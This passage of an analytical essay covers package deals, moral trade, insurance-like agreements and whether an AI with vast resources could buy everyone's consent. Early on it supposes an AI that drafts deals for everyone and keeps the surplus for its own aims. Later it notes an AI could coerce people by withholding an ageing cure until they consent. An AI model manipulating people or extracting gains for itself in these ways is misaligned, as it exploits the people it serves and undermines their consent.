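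Packages can also hide items that nobody would accept separately. Under majority rule, the person who designs the packages can use this to make everyone worse off. Casella and Macé report an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three voters and three projects, where each voter gains 3 from one project and loses 2 from each of the others. The designer cuts every project in half and makes three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Under each bill, two voters gain 0.5 and the third loses 2, so all three bills pass and every voter ends up with a net loss of 1.

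A unanimity rule would stop all three bills, but it would not keep every bad item out of a package. Suppose Ann drafts the package of X and Y and adds a project that gives her 1, costs Ben 3 and costs Cem 1, so that the package now gives Ann 8, Ben 3 and Cem 1. If she makes it a take-it-or-leave-it offer, all three do better by accepting, even though the extra project costs Ben and Cem a total of 4 and gives Ann only 1. An AI working for Ben could point this out and suggest that he pay Ann 2 to remove the project, which would leave both of them better off. But an AI that drafted packages for everyone would be in Ann's position. It could choose a package that left people just enough better off than the status quo to accept it, and use the remaining gains for its own aims.

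## Trades between people with different moral views

Ann, Ben and Cem each cared about how the projects affected them. People also care about how others behave, and two people with different moral views can each agree to change their own behaviour if the other does the same. Ord calls this moral trade and defines it as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

In his first case, Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help people in poor countries, but he eats meat because he finds it convenient and doesn't think that animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul eats no meat. The poor receive several hundred dollars a year because Paul gives up meat. Victoria would not have given that much for the sake of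 the poor alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. As in logrolling, each concedes on the issue that matters less to them.

Victoria could also pay strangers to give up meat. Governments and charities already make deals like this. In 1987 the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc counts this as a moral trade and notes that more than 140 similar swaps have followed.

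Pelc also points out a difference from ordinary trade. Someone who likes blueberries is better off among people who prefer raspberries, but Victoria would rather Paul agreed with her about animals, because then she would not have to pay him.

### Opposed campaigns

People can trade even when they hold opposite views on the same issue. In Ord's second case, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker points out that their donations will cancel each other out, and that they both admire Oxfam, which fights poverty.

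Suppose each of them values $1,000 for their own campaign at +10, $1,000 for the other campaign at −10, and $1,000 for Oxfam at +3.

| | Rebecca | Christopher |
|---|---|---|
| Both give to their campaigns | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to Oxfam | +6 | +6 |
| Only Christopher gives to Oxfam | +13 | −7 |
| Only Rebecca gives to Oxfam | −7 | +13 |

The first row is the status quo, which Ord calls the default. The other three rows are all Pareto optimal, but only "both give to Oxfam" is in the agreed set.

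The planned donations don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 of it and give the other $9,000 to his campaign. The trade can also work if the two disagree about whose campaign is more effective. If each thinks the other side's campaign is only half as effective as their own, each values the original pair of donations at +5, which is still less than 6. Ord calculates that people with these beliefs should trade if a dollar for Oxfam is worth more to them than 25 cents for their own campaign.

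Sometimes no option suits both people. Ord imagines two people with a free Sunday afternoon. They would achieve far more by working together, but each thinks helping with the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. Suppose that, compared with working alone, a joint afternoon on one person's project is worth +6 to that person and −1 to the other. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect +2.5. Alternatively, they can work on one person's project, and that person can move some of her donations to a charity the other prefers. In Ord's example, both people gain more from this arrangement than from the coin toss.

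### Will they do it, and would they have done it anyway?

Rebecca does best if Christopher gives to Oxfam and she secretly funds her campaign. Ord uses the term "factual trust" for confidence that the other person will keep the bargain. As with other commitment problems, deposits and instalments can help, but some promises are hard to check. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in states where the result was certain. Each agreed to vote for the other's candidate, so that Gore would gain votes where they could matter and Nader would keep his share of the national vote. Because the ballot is secret, neither voter could confirm that the other had kept the agreement.

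Victoria also has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat without the deal. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and it amounts to agreeing on the status quo. Contracts and inspections don't help, because nobody can observe what Paul would otherwise have eaten. Even Paul can't be sure what he would have done five years from now. Ord therefore recommends short deals between people who know each other well.

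jefftk (2014), in *Counterfactual Trust*, observes that the problem seldom comes up when people buy milk, because no shop was about to give it away. It does come up when a neighbour offers, for a fee, not to build an extra storey that would block your view of the sea. He may really want the storey, or he may have thought of it only because you would pay him to drop the idea. In a busy market for vegetarianism, some people might eat meat just so that they could sell a promise to stop.

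Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people who thought their offers were doing harm would stop making them. That is too optimistic, because Victoria's own payment to Paul may do good and add very little to the general incentive to eat meat. She and the other buyers would then each have no reason to stop, even if their payments together do more harm than good.

A company called Repledge tried to build a market for cases like Rebecca and Christopher's. Its first attempt, in 2012, stalled when the Federal Election Commission, which regulates American campaign money, split 3–3 on whether it was legal. The commission approved a later plan for the 2016 presidential election (FEC, *AO 2015-08*, 2015). If supporters pledged $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other, $1,400 would go to charities the donors had chosen and the remaining $300 to the first candidate.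 Repledge would place a hold on each donor's credit card, which solves the problem of factual trust. But a Democrat who had never meant to give the party anything could pledge $100, cancel $100 of Republican money, and send her own $100 to a charity she was going to support anyway. Pelc reports that the platform never ran because it lacked funds.

Such schemes may also be rare for reasons other than money. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that each side overrates its own campaign, and that the weaker side doesn't want to admit its weakness by accepting an exchange rate other than one to one. Some organisations also do work that their opponents' spending does not cancel out. Planned Parenthood, for example, lobbies for abortion rights but also provides medical care. And people may donate to show which side they are on, in which case a cancelled donation is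 no use to them.

### Which moral theories allow it

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so those who want fewer animals to suffer don't mind whose diet changes. This gives them good reason to trade, but they are hard to trust because, under most versions of their theory, they should break a promise whenever that would do more good and nobody would find out.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, so they can't offer to do anything they consider forbidden. A vegetarian who thinks eating meat is always wrong could not eat one steak in return for ten other people giving up meat. Victoria's donation breaks no such rule, though, and someone who thinks promises must always be kept makes a reliable partner. A deontologist might still object that Paul's vegetarianism has no moral worth because he gave up meat for the sake of the deal. Ord replies that the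 threat of prison also gives people a selfish reason not to murder, and we are still glad when it deters them.

A virtue ethicist cares mainly about character, and paying Paul to act compassionately does not make him compassionate. But Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, so the habit might change him. If it did, Victoria would have what she wanted, but she would be paying Paul for something he would now do without payment.

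None of these theories rules out moral trade altogether. A theory could do that only by holding that bargaining over moral beliefs is itself wrong.

### What 4,300 Americans said

Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, ran two survey experiments before the 2024 presidential election to find out how many people would accept such a deal. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a cause on their own side, with half considering party politics and half considering abortion. They then imagined that they met Taylor, who was about to give $100 to the other side, and that a friend suggested they both give their money to a charity instead. Respondents had already chosen the charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental group. The deal was accepted by 86 percent of those considering party politics and 73 percent of those considering abortion.

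Pelc also asked everyone, including those who accepted, what might make them hesitate.

| Main concern | Party politics | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses its money better | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries outweigh moral ones. This is clear for party politics but less clear for abortion, where the two moral objections together make up 29 percent of answers, a larger share than distrust of Taylor.

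Before they saw the deal, half of the respondents read a short explanation of logrolling in the US Congress, and the rest read about how a bill becomes law. Pelc expected the first text to make moral trade seem normal, but it significantly lowered support. Perhaps people dislike such deals between politicians, or perhaps the comparison made them notice that they were bargaining over principles. The drop was larger among people who lean towards fixed moral rules, and Pelc found none among those who lean towards judging by results. But the estimate for the second group is so imprecise that the true effect could be just as large as in the first.

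Pelc made the deal less attractive in the second experiment, which ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, the last days of the campaign. All 2,139 respondents were Democrats or Republicans, and the shared cause was the upkeep of public parks, which few people feel strongly about. Even so, 83 percent accepted, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones. The acceptance rate was almost the same whether Pelc described the person on the other side as moderate or strongly committed.

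Pelc had expected strong partisans to be more reluctant because they give up more when they don't donate, but they also gain more when the other side doesn't donate. If Rebecca and Christopher felt twice as strongly about guns, giving to Oxfam together would still be worth +6 to each of them, while the loss from being cheated would grow from 7 to 17. So strong partisans may hold back because they have more to lose from a broken promise, and a platform that held the money could persuade some of them to take part.

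Nobody in these experiments gave away real money. Respondents also could not choose to give their $100 to the hospital regardless of what Taylor did. Some of those who accepted may have preferred hospitals to political parties anyway, in which case Taylor would gain nothing from a deal with them.

Pelc also tested whether agreeing to a deal makes people more tolerant of the other party, and found no statistically significant effect. *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a later version that Pelc presented at Nuffield College in February 2026, nevertheless suggests in its abstract that moral trade may itself foster tolerance. The abstract reports the same number of respondents, so the earlier result is a reason to treat this suggestion with caution.

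### Goods that satisfy two views at once

Both experiments relied on a cause the two sides could share. Pelc warns that such causes become scarcer as more issues divide people along party lines. Two people who disagree about everything have nothing to offer each other, whereas a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can trade easily because neither has strong feelings about the other's cause.

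In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider how people with very advanced AI might divide up the resources of space. They expect AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would solve the problem of factual trust but not that of counterfactual trust. In one simple trade they describe, if most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, they could have the whole Milky Way, and a minority who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

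Trade is harder when both groups always want more of the same resources. They may then look for a hybrid good that serves both views. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, and each controls one galaxy. If each pursues its own aim, each gets one galaxy's worth of what it values. If they instead fill both galaxies with beings who are both blissful and wise, and each group finds this 90 percent as good as its own ideal, each gets 1.8 galaxies' worth. Both groups gain only if each finds the hybrid more than half as good as its own ideal.

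Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two groups can therefore at most double what they get. A hundred groups could in theory get a hundred times as much, but only from something close to ideal on all hundred views, which probably doesn't exist.

People with similar moral views may gain the least from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both care above all about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods in the same act, so Annie and Bob have little to trade. Either of them could make a better bargain with Claudia, for example by worshipping in a way that does not damage forests.

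Large groups can gain more from something that everyone values a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy strangers. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they all create happy strangers instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better overall. But each person would do better still by continuing to make copies while the others switch. Forethought thinks taxes are the most reliable solution, but under a unanimity rule anyone could veto them. It doubts that even advanced technology would let voluntary contracts solve the problem.

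### When both sides agree and the result is still bad

A moral trade improves things only according to the views of the people who make it. The votes Gore gained through swaps, for example, made things worse in the eyes of George W. Bush's supporters. Ord thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade, because outsiders will approve of many of the trades.

That may be true on average, but under a unanimity rule each outsider who loses has a veto, so it matters whether moral disapproval counts as a loss. If it does, almost every trade makes someone worse off, since even Paul's vegetarianism will offend someone who thinks people ought to eat meat. If it doesn't, Victoria's satisfaction at Paul's diet should not count as a gain either, and their deal leaves both of them worse off because she has less money and he has no meat. A group could count moral gains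 for the people who trade and ignore moral losses for everyone else, but it would need a reason for treating them differently.

Both sides of a trade may also be wrong about morality. Ord expects people's moral views to cluster near the truth, if there is one, so trades that satisfy those views will usually be improvements. This argument is least convincing for beings who can't bargain. Animals benefit from the deal between Victoria and Paul only because Victoria cares about them and has something to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a minority who care about digital minds could likewise pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well. If nobody with resources cares about such beings, nobody will make an offer on their behalf, and everyone who has a say can agree to a deal that ignores their interests.

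The default also affects the result. Tomasik imagines a contest for the future between ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it even if that means removing most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning everything, worth 100, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. A compromise that keeps the large animals and the variety of species but removes most of the insects might be worth 60 to each. If the welfarists had only a 10 percent chance of winning, however, they would gain from any deal worth more than 10 to them, however much suffering it left. A group can worsen the other side's default further by threatening to do what that side finds abhorrent.

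## Agreements made before anyone knows who will lose

In Tomasik's example, ecologists and animal welfarists can compromise because neither side knows which will win. Once one side has won, it has little reason to give anything up. Insurance also depends on people not knowing in advance who will suffer a loss.

Suppose Ann and Cem farm on opposite banks of a river that floods one bank each year, with either bank equally likely. The lucky farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain and the other 36. Each farmer's well-being is the square root of the number of sacks, so each extra sack adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Without an agreement, each farmer scores 10 or 6, an average of 8. If they share the harvest equally, each gets 68 sacks every year and scores about 8.25. Both accept this before the flood because it raises their average well-being, even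 though the total harvest is still 136 sacks. If they wait until after the flood to negotiate, the lucky farmer would lose 32 sacks by sharing and would veto the agreement.

### Agreeing on rules

Buchanan and Tullock apply this reasoning to constitutions. People choosing a society's basic rules do not know which side of later disputes they will be on, so they may all accept a rule even if they would never all agree on every decision made under it. In *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, they give the example of two hunters who may both accept a rule for sharing the catch if it is proposed before the hunt. Afterwards, the hunter who caught more would probably attribute it to his skill and resist sharing.

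In the same way, people might all accept taxes that take money from them in good years and support them in bad ones. They could not easily buy such "income insurance" privately, because few people have enough money at the start of their lives to pay for it, and anyone insured can work less and claim more. A state scheme would also face the problem of people working less to claim more, but Buchanan and Tullock think that people would tolerate it more readily if everyone had to take part.

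People may even agree unanimously to give up their vetoes. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock have each person weigh two costs when choosing a voting rule. Under a stricter rule, others can harm her less often, but bargaining costs more, most of all under unanimity. Suppose she expects harmful decisions to cost her 10 under majority rule, 3 under a three-quarters rule and nothing under unanimity, while bargaining would cost her 1, 4 and 30. The three-quarters rule has the lowest total cost, 7. For changes to property rights, which could ruin her, she might still insist on something close to unanimity.

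The rule they choose may later produce results that none of them would have accepted at the start. Buchanan and Tullock expect a majority to redistribute more income than people would have agreed to in advance, and nothing guarantees that the money will go to the poor.

### When uncertainty blocks a reform

Uncertainty can also prevent agreement. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, describe an economy where most people would gain from freer trade but a majority votes against it. Of every 100 people, 40 work in an industry that would grow, and each would gain 0.2. The other 60 work in an industry that would shrink. Twenty of them would move to the growing industry and also gain 0.2 each, while the remaining 40 would each lose 0.2. But nobody in the shrinking industry knows who the 20 will be. Each has a one in three chance of gaining and a two in three chance of losing,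 so each expects to lose about 0.067. All 60 vote against the reform, even though everyone knows that 60 of the 100 would gain from it.

Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a reform that most of them later regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 90 people work in the shrinking industry, of whom 20 would gain 0.3 each and 70 would lose 0.067 each. None of them knows which group they will be in, so each expects to gain 0.015 on average and votes yes. Once the 70 losers know who they are, they can repeal the reform. Voters don't reconsider a rejected reform in the same way, because nobody finds out who would have gained, so Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business owners, who later became open trade's firmest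 defenders. A comment by the economist Antonio Ciccone, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that people move into the industries that benefit from a reform and then vote to keep it.

The hunters agree because they all face the same odds. The workers disagree because 40 of them already know that they will gain, while each of the other 60 will probably lose. If the workers did not even know which industry they would work in, all 100 would expect to gain 0.04 and would accept the reform.

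A side payment can make up for the unequal odds. The 60 expect to lose 4 in total, and the 40 are sure to gain 8 in total. If the 40 paid each of the 60 0.1 in advance, everyone would expect to gain. But 40 of the 60 would still lose 0.2 each, and the payment would cover only half of that. The winners could instead promise to compensate the actual losers later, but Fernandez and Rodrik warn that the winners would then be a majority and could break the promise.

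### Two powers and 10,000 units

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements that people could make before an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress in AI. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. If 1 unit has a utility of 0, then 10 units have a utility of 1 and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. The gamble has an average utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, 50 times as much.

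Both powers would prefer any split that gives each more than 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If the powers start at even odds and wait until one of them has a 90 percent chance, the surplus falls to 6,016, whichever side is ahead. Forethought proves that the expected surplus shrinks as the powers learn more, whatever the current odds. The stronger side may still want to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

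This result depends heavily on the logarithm. A government that valued every unit equally would rate the gamble at 5,000.5 units and turn down the equal split. With the logarithm, even if both sides were overconfident and each believed it had a 90 percent chance of winning, each would want at least 3,981 units, so both would still accept the equal split. The split fails once either side puts its chance above about 92 percent.

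Forethought is cautiously hopeful that AI could help enforce such a deal, though a power strong enough to take everything could ignore it, as the king with an army could. It also argues that such voluntary deals hurt nobody else. Here, that is true only if the rest of the world would have got nothing anyway.

### Deals about future wealth and moral questions

People can also insure each other against uncertainty about how rich the world will become. In Forethought's example, two people will each have 100 units if the world becomes very rich and 10 if it does not, with even chances. One values every unit equally, while the other is more cautious and has logarithmic utility. They agree that the cautious person will give the other 30 units in the rich case and receive 8 in the poor one. The cautious person then ends up with 70 or 18, which is as good to him as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6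 without the deal. The other person ends up with 130 or 2, an average of 66, up from 55.

Forethought proposes similar deals about moral questions. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that further inquiry will support totalism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Ava thinks resources would then do 100 times as much good, while Ben values them equally either way. Each will have 50 units of resources whatever the answer. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is wrong. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. With many partners like Ben, she could increase it about ninefold. The increase could never exceed tenfold, however high the moral stakes, because totalism has only a 10 percent chance of being right.

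Somebody has to decide who has won, and Forethought suggests a future AI that both people trust. The two of them would have to agree on which AI to use and how to word the question.

People have to make such deals before they know who will lose, just as they have to insure a house before lightning strikes it. Once everyone knows that totalism is right, Ava's promise to pay if it is wrong is worth nothing to Ben.

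Acting early also means acting before people understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought therefore suggests testing whether people understand a deal, letting a court or a future AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them, and limiting how much of their future resources people can stake, perhaps to 10 percent. The limit looks most dependable because it reduces the damage without anyone judging how wise a deal was.

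### Agreement that rests on a mistake

Ann and Cem share their harvests because they agree about the flood and both dislike risk. People can also agree on a plan only because they disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At 85 percent, the duel has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for each. Both therefore prefer to fight, although they cannot both have an 85 percent chance of winning.

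*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and they would welcome that. The others love the old ways and expect the bridge to only make life a little more convenient. Mongin calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to pay for the bridge. In his view, a preference is not a reason in itself, so the outsider must look at why people want the bridge, and their reasons conflict.

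Mongin extends this argument to cases where everyone knows the facts. Suppose the bridge will certainly end the old way of life and also make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both accept the bridge as a whole. Mongin thinks this agreement doesn't count in the bridge's favor either. This view goes too far, because it would also discredit the package of X and Y, which Ann accepts for the sake of X and Cem for the sake of Y. They want different things, but neither is mistaken about what they will get.

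In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) accept trades based on different tastes and reject only those that require contradictory beliefs. Under their test, everyone involved must prefer the deal, and they must all still prefer it under some single belief about the odds, even if none of them holds that belief.

An even bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel fails the test because one person gains on average only if the chance is above one half, and the other only if it is below. An investment can pass the test. For example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of earning $10 million. Barry puts the chance at 30 percent, but he provides the $1 million she needs in return for half of the profit. Both would gain on average if the chance of success is above one in six. The equal split between the United States and China also passes,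 even if each side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, because both would accept the split if they thought the odds were even.

Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on exact probabilities.

People can also be misled when they agree about the odds. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so both say their colours probably differ. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related point that people may agree on something they would all reject if they pooled their information. An AI that wants meaningful consent should therefore help people share what they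 know before it asks them to agree.

### An AI that settles bets

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks which policies are Pareto optimal for an AI that acts for two people with different beliefs, when each person judges the policies by their own beliefs.

Alice and Bob have a robot that will either divide a cake equally or give it all to one of them. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. If the robot always divides the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27.

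Critch proves that a Pareto optimal AI must shift its priorities in this way. The AI starts with a weight for each person and multiplies it by the probability that person gave to what the AI then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, observing one red cake puts Alice ahead by 9 to 1. Three such independent observations would put her ahead by 729 to 1. If the two people share beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the work, traces this special case to the economist John Harsanyi.

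The cake policy fails the no-betting test because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. One of them will get 30 and the other nothing, when both could have had 20. Critch notes that an AI that served only Alice could also be Pareto optimal. His theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. An AI with good information about its own sensors could tell them what colour to expect, and if they believed it, neither would want the bet.

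### Does earlier consent bind the person who loses?

Suppose Bob accepts the policy, the cake looks red, and he now wants back the veto he had when he agreed. If losing were enough to release him, insurance would be impossible, because the farmer whose field stayed dry could always refuse to share. A unanimity rule therefore has to treat an agreement, once made, as part of the status quo. Otherwise anyone who lost by such an agreement could undo it.

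Bob has a better case if he misunderstood the policy when he accepted it. Forethought makes a similar distinction between being unlucky and having reasoned badly from the start. This distinction is hard to apply because anyone who loses has a reason to claim they misunderstood.

It also matters how much the loser has left. Ann and Cem's agreement guarantees each of them 68 sacks, so even the farmer who has to share does reasonably well, whereas the duel leaves one man dead. It is easier to hold people to agreements that reduce their risks than to bets in which they could lose everything, especially if they cannot earn it back.

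Under a rule that requires actual agreement, earlier consent cannot bind people who never gave it. A worker who already knows that he will lose his job to free trade may admit that he would have accepted it before he knew, but nobody asked him then. If two powers divided up the galaxies, their agreement would also govern people born centuries later, who would know from birth which side they were on. Econlib's review of *The Calculus of Consent* argues that it does not matter that nobody ever signed a social contract, because the contract is only a way of expressing that everyone needs to agree on the basic rules, but this argument does not supply the actual agreement that such a rule requires.

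## Whether an AI with vast resources could buy everyone's consent

A worker who already knows that he will lose his job under free trade would accept it only if someone paid him. An AI that had made the world a thousand times richer might be able to pay everyone in his position. Drexler argues that growth on this scale would also give people much less reason to fight over shares.

### Why a fight would no longer be worth it

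If total resources grow enough, someone could take a large share "and everyone would still be way ahead", as Drexler puts it. Suppose two parties each hold 0.5 units. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up with 0.15 units, far less than it had. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 100 units, 200 times what it had.

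Drexler uses logarithmic utility, as in the example of the United States and China. With natural logarithms, a party gains one unit of well-being each time its resources multiply by about 2.7. If the parties split the thousandfold growth equally, each goes from 0.5 to 500, a gain of 6.9. Getting 90 percent instead of half adds only 0.59. A party that starts a war over the larger share therefore risks the gain of 6.9 for an extra 0.59.

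The extra 0.59 does not shrink as the world gets richer, because with logarithmic utility 90 percent of any total is worth 0.59 more than half of it. Growth only increases what a party can lose. Suppose a party whose grab fails is left with its original 0.5. The table shows how likely the grab must be to succeed before it is worth trying, for three ways of valuing resources. In the last row, a party with resources *w* has a utility of *w*/(1 + *w*), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

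| | After 50% growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 29% | 56% |
| Logarithmic utility | 41% | 92% |
| Utility of *w*/(1 + *w*) | 39% | 99.9% |

Drexler doubts that the logarithm fits such large sums. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 counts the same as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people with $100,000 would care far more about the first. That makes them more like the party in the bottom row, which strengthens his argument.

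The argument also requires the parties to treat the whole expansion as a single decision. Growth of about a thousandfold could instead come as ten doublings. If the parties fight over each doubling separately, and a failed grab forfeits only that round's growth, a grab is worth trying with a 54 percent chance of success.

The party with 100 units must also be able to keep them, even though its rival has 900 and could buy far more weapons. Drexler thinks that purely defensive systems could protect the weaker side, but he leaves the details to further research.

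Even then, Drexler describes futures in which "(almost) everyone is better off". Unanimity also requires the consent of the few who are not, so the AI would still have to compensate them.

### How much money makes up for a loss

The more wealth a party has, the less it values gaining more. This gives it less reason to fight over wealth, but also makes wealth less useful as compensation. If a party with 500 units cares little about gaining 400 more, offering it those 400 units does little to compensate it.

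With logarithmic utility, a person who loses 5 units of well-being needs 148 times their present wealth to be as well off as before. A person who loses 10 units needs 22,000 times their wealth. A loss of 5 units is as bad as losing more than 99 percent of one's wealth, and some people might find being driven from their homeland that bad.

Suppose everyone starts with 1 unit of wealth and the AI has 1,000 units per person to hand out. It could compensate everyone for a loss of 5 and have most of its wealth left. It could compensate only about 4.5 percent of people for a loss of 10, provided the rest were content to stay as they were.

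But the AI would have to know who those people were. If anyone could collect 22,000 units by claiming a loss of 10, nearly everyone would claim it. In the wind farm example, the AI solved this problem by paying every resident enough to cover the largest possible loss. Here it would have less than a twentieth of the money needed to do that.

If utility has an upper limit, some losses are too large for any payment to make up. With a utility of *w*/(1 + *w*), where *w* is wealth, a person with a wealth of 9 has a utility of 0.9 and can never exceed 1, so no payment can make up for a loss of more than 0.1. A person with a wealth of 1 has a utility of 0.5, so money can make up for any loss smaller than 0.5. To accept a loss of 0.05, the poorer person needs another 0.22 units of wealth and the richer one needs another 10, while someone with a wealth of 99 would refuse any sum.

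Consent would cost an AI much more if it made everyone rich before asking for it. Even with logarithmic utility, a person who is a thousand times richer needs a thousand times as much money to make up for the same loss. The AI would do better to offer the wealth and the unwelcome change as one package.

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about people who want a comfortable life and then value every further unit of resources equally. Suppose a comfortable life takes 1 unit and is worth 100 to such a person, while each further unit is worth 1. The AI can give him a gain of 100 with 1 unit before he is comfortable, but needs 100 units to give him the same gain afterwards.

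These calculations may underrate what an AI could offer, because they assume that wealth will only buy more of what it buys now. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that people might stop dying of old age soon after superintelligence arrives. Even billionaires cannot buy a cure for ageing today, so offering one might persuade people whom more money would not. But the cure would work as a payment only if people could not get it without agreeing, and an AI that withheld it until everyone consented would be putting them under heavy pressure.

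### Rank, places and power

There are some things that growth cannot give everyone, such as a higher rank, because when one person moves up, someone else moves down. Drexler proposes leaving the ranking unchanged while everyone gets richer. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, and the poorest people would have orbital spacecraft.

If the AI multiplies everyone's wealth by the same factor, everyone keeps their rank, but the gaps stay the same in proportion. Suppose one person has 99 units and another has 1. If both fortunes grow a thousandfold, they have 99,000 and 1,000. If the AI instead divides the new wealth equally, they have 50,049 and 49,951. The richer person now has about 500 times what he started with, but he has lost almost all of his lead. If he cares enough about the lead, he will veto the equal division. The AI cannot compensate him for the lost lead with money,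 because enough money would restore it.

A rich person might lose his position even without an agreement. Bostrom and colleagues warn that superintelligence could change who is rich and who is poor to an unusual degree. Someone rich who expects this may accept a smaller lead in return for security.

Some objects and places are also unique. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could probably buy most of them, but museums would keep some, and some owners would refuse to sell for sentimental reasons. Making him and the owners a thousand times richer would not create any more of these coins. Similarly, if ten families want the only house on a lake, nine will go without it however rich they all become. The AI could build nine perfect copies, which might satisfy families who want the view but not a family whose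 grandparents lived in the original.

Power over joint decisions is also limited, because one person's share can grow only if somebody else's shrinks, but everyone can have power over their own life at once. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. An AI could satisfy people who want only to control their own lives, but not everyone who wants power over others, which Drexler admits remains a problem even with great abundance. Many people also want a say in how their society is run, and they would lose it if an AI took over the government.

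In November 2026, a public dispute arose over whether people should consent to AI authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that refusing would be irrational once an AI is clearly better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, said that God had given dominion over the earth to humanity and not to robots.

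Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as rejecting any sacrifice of legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". He had earlier said that AI should take over some life-critical decisions, but that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions.

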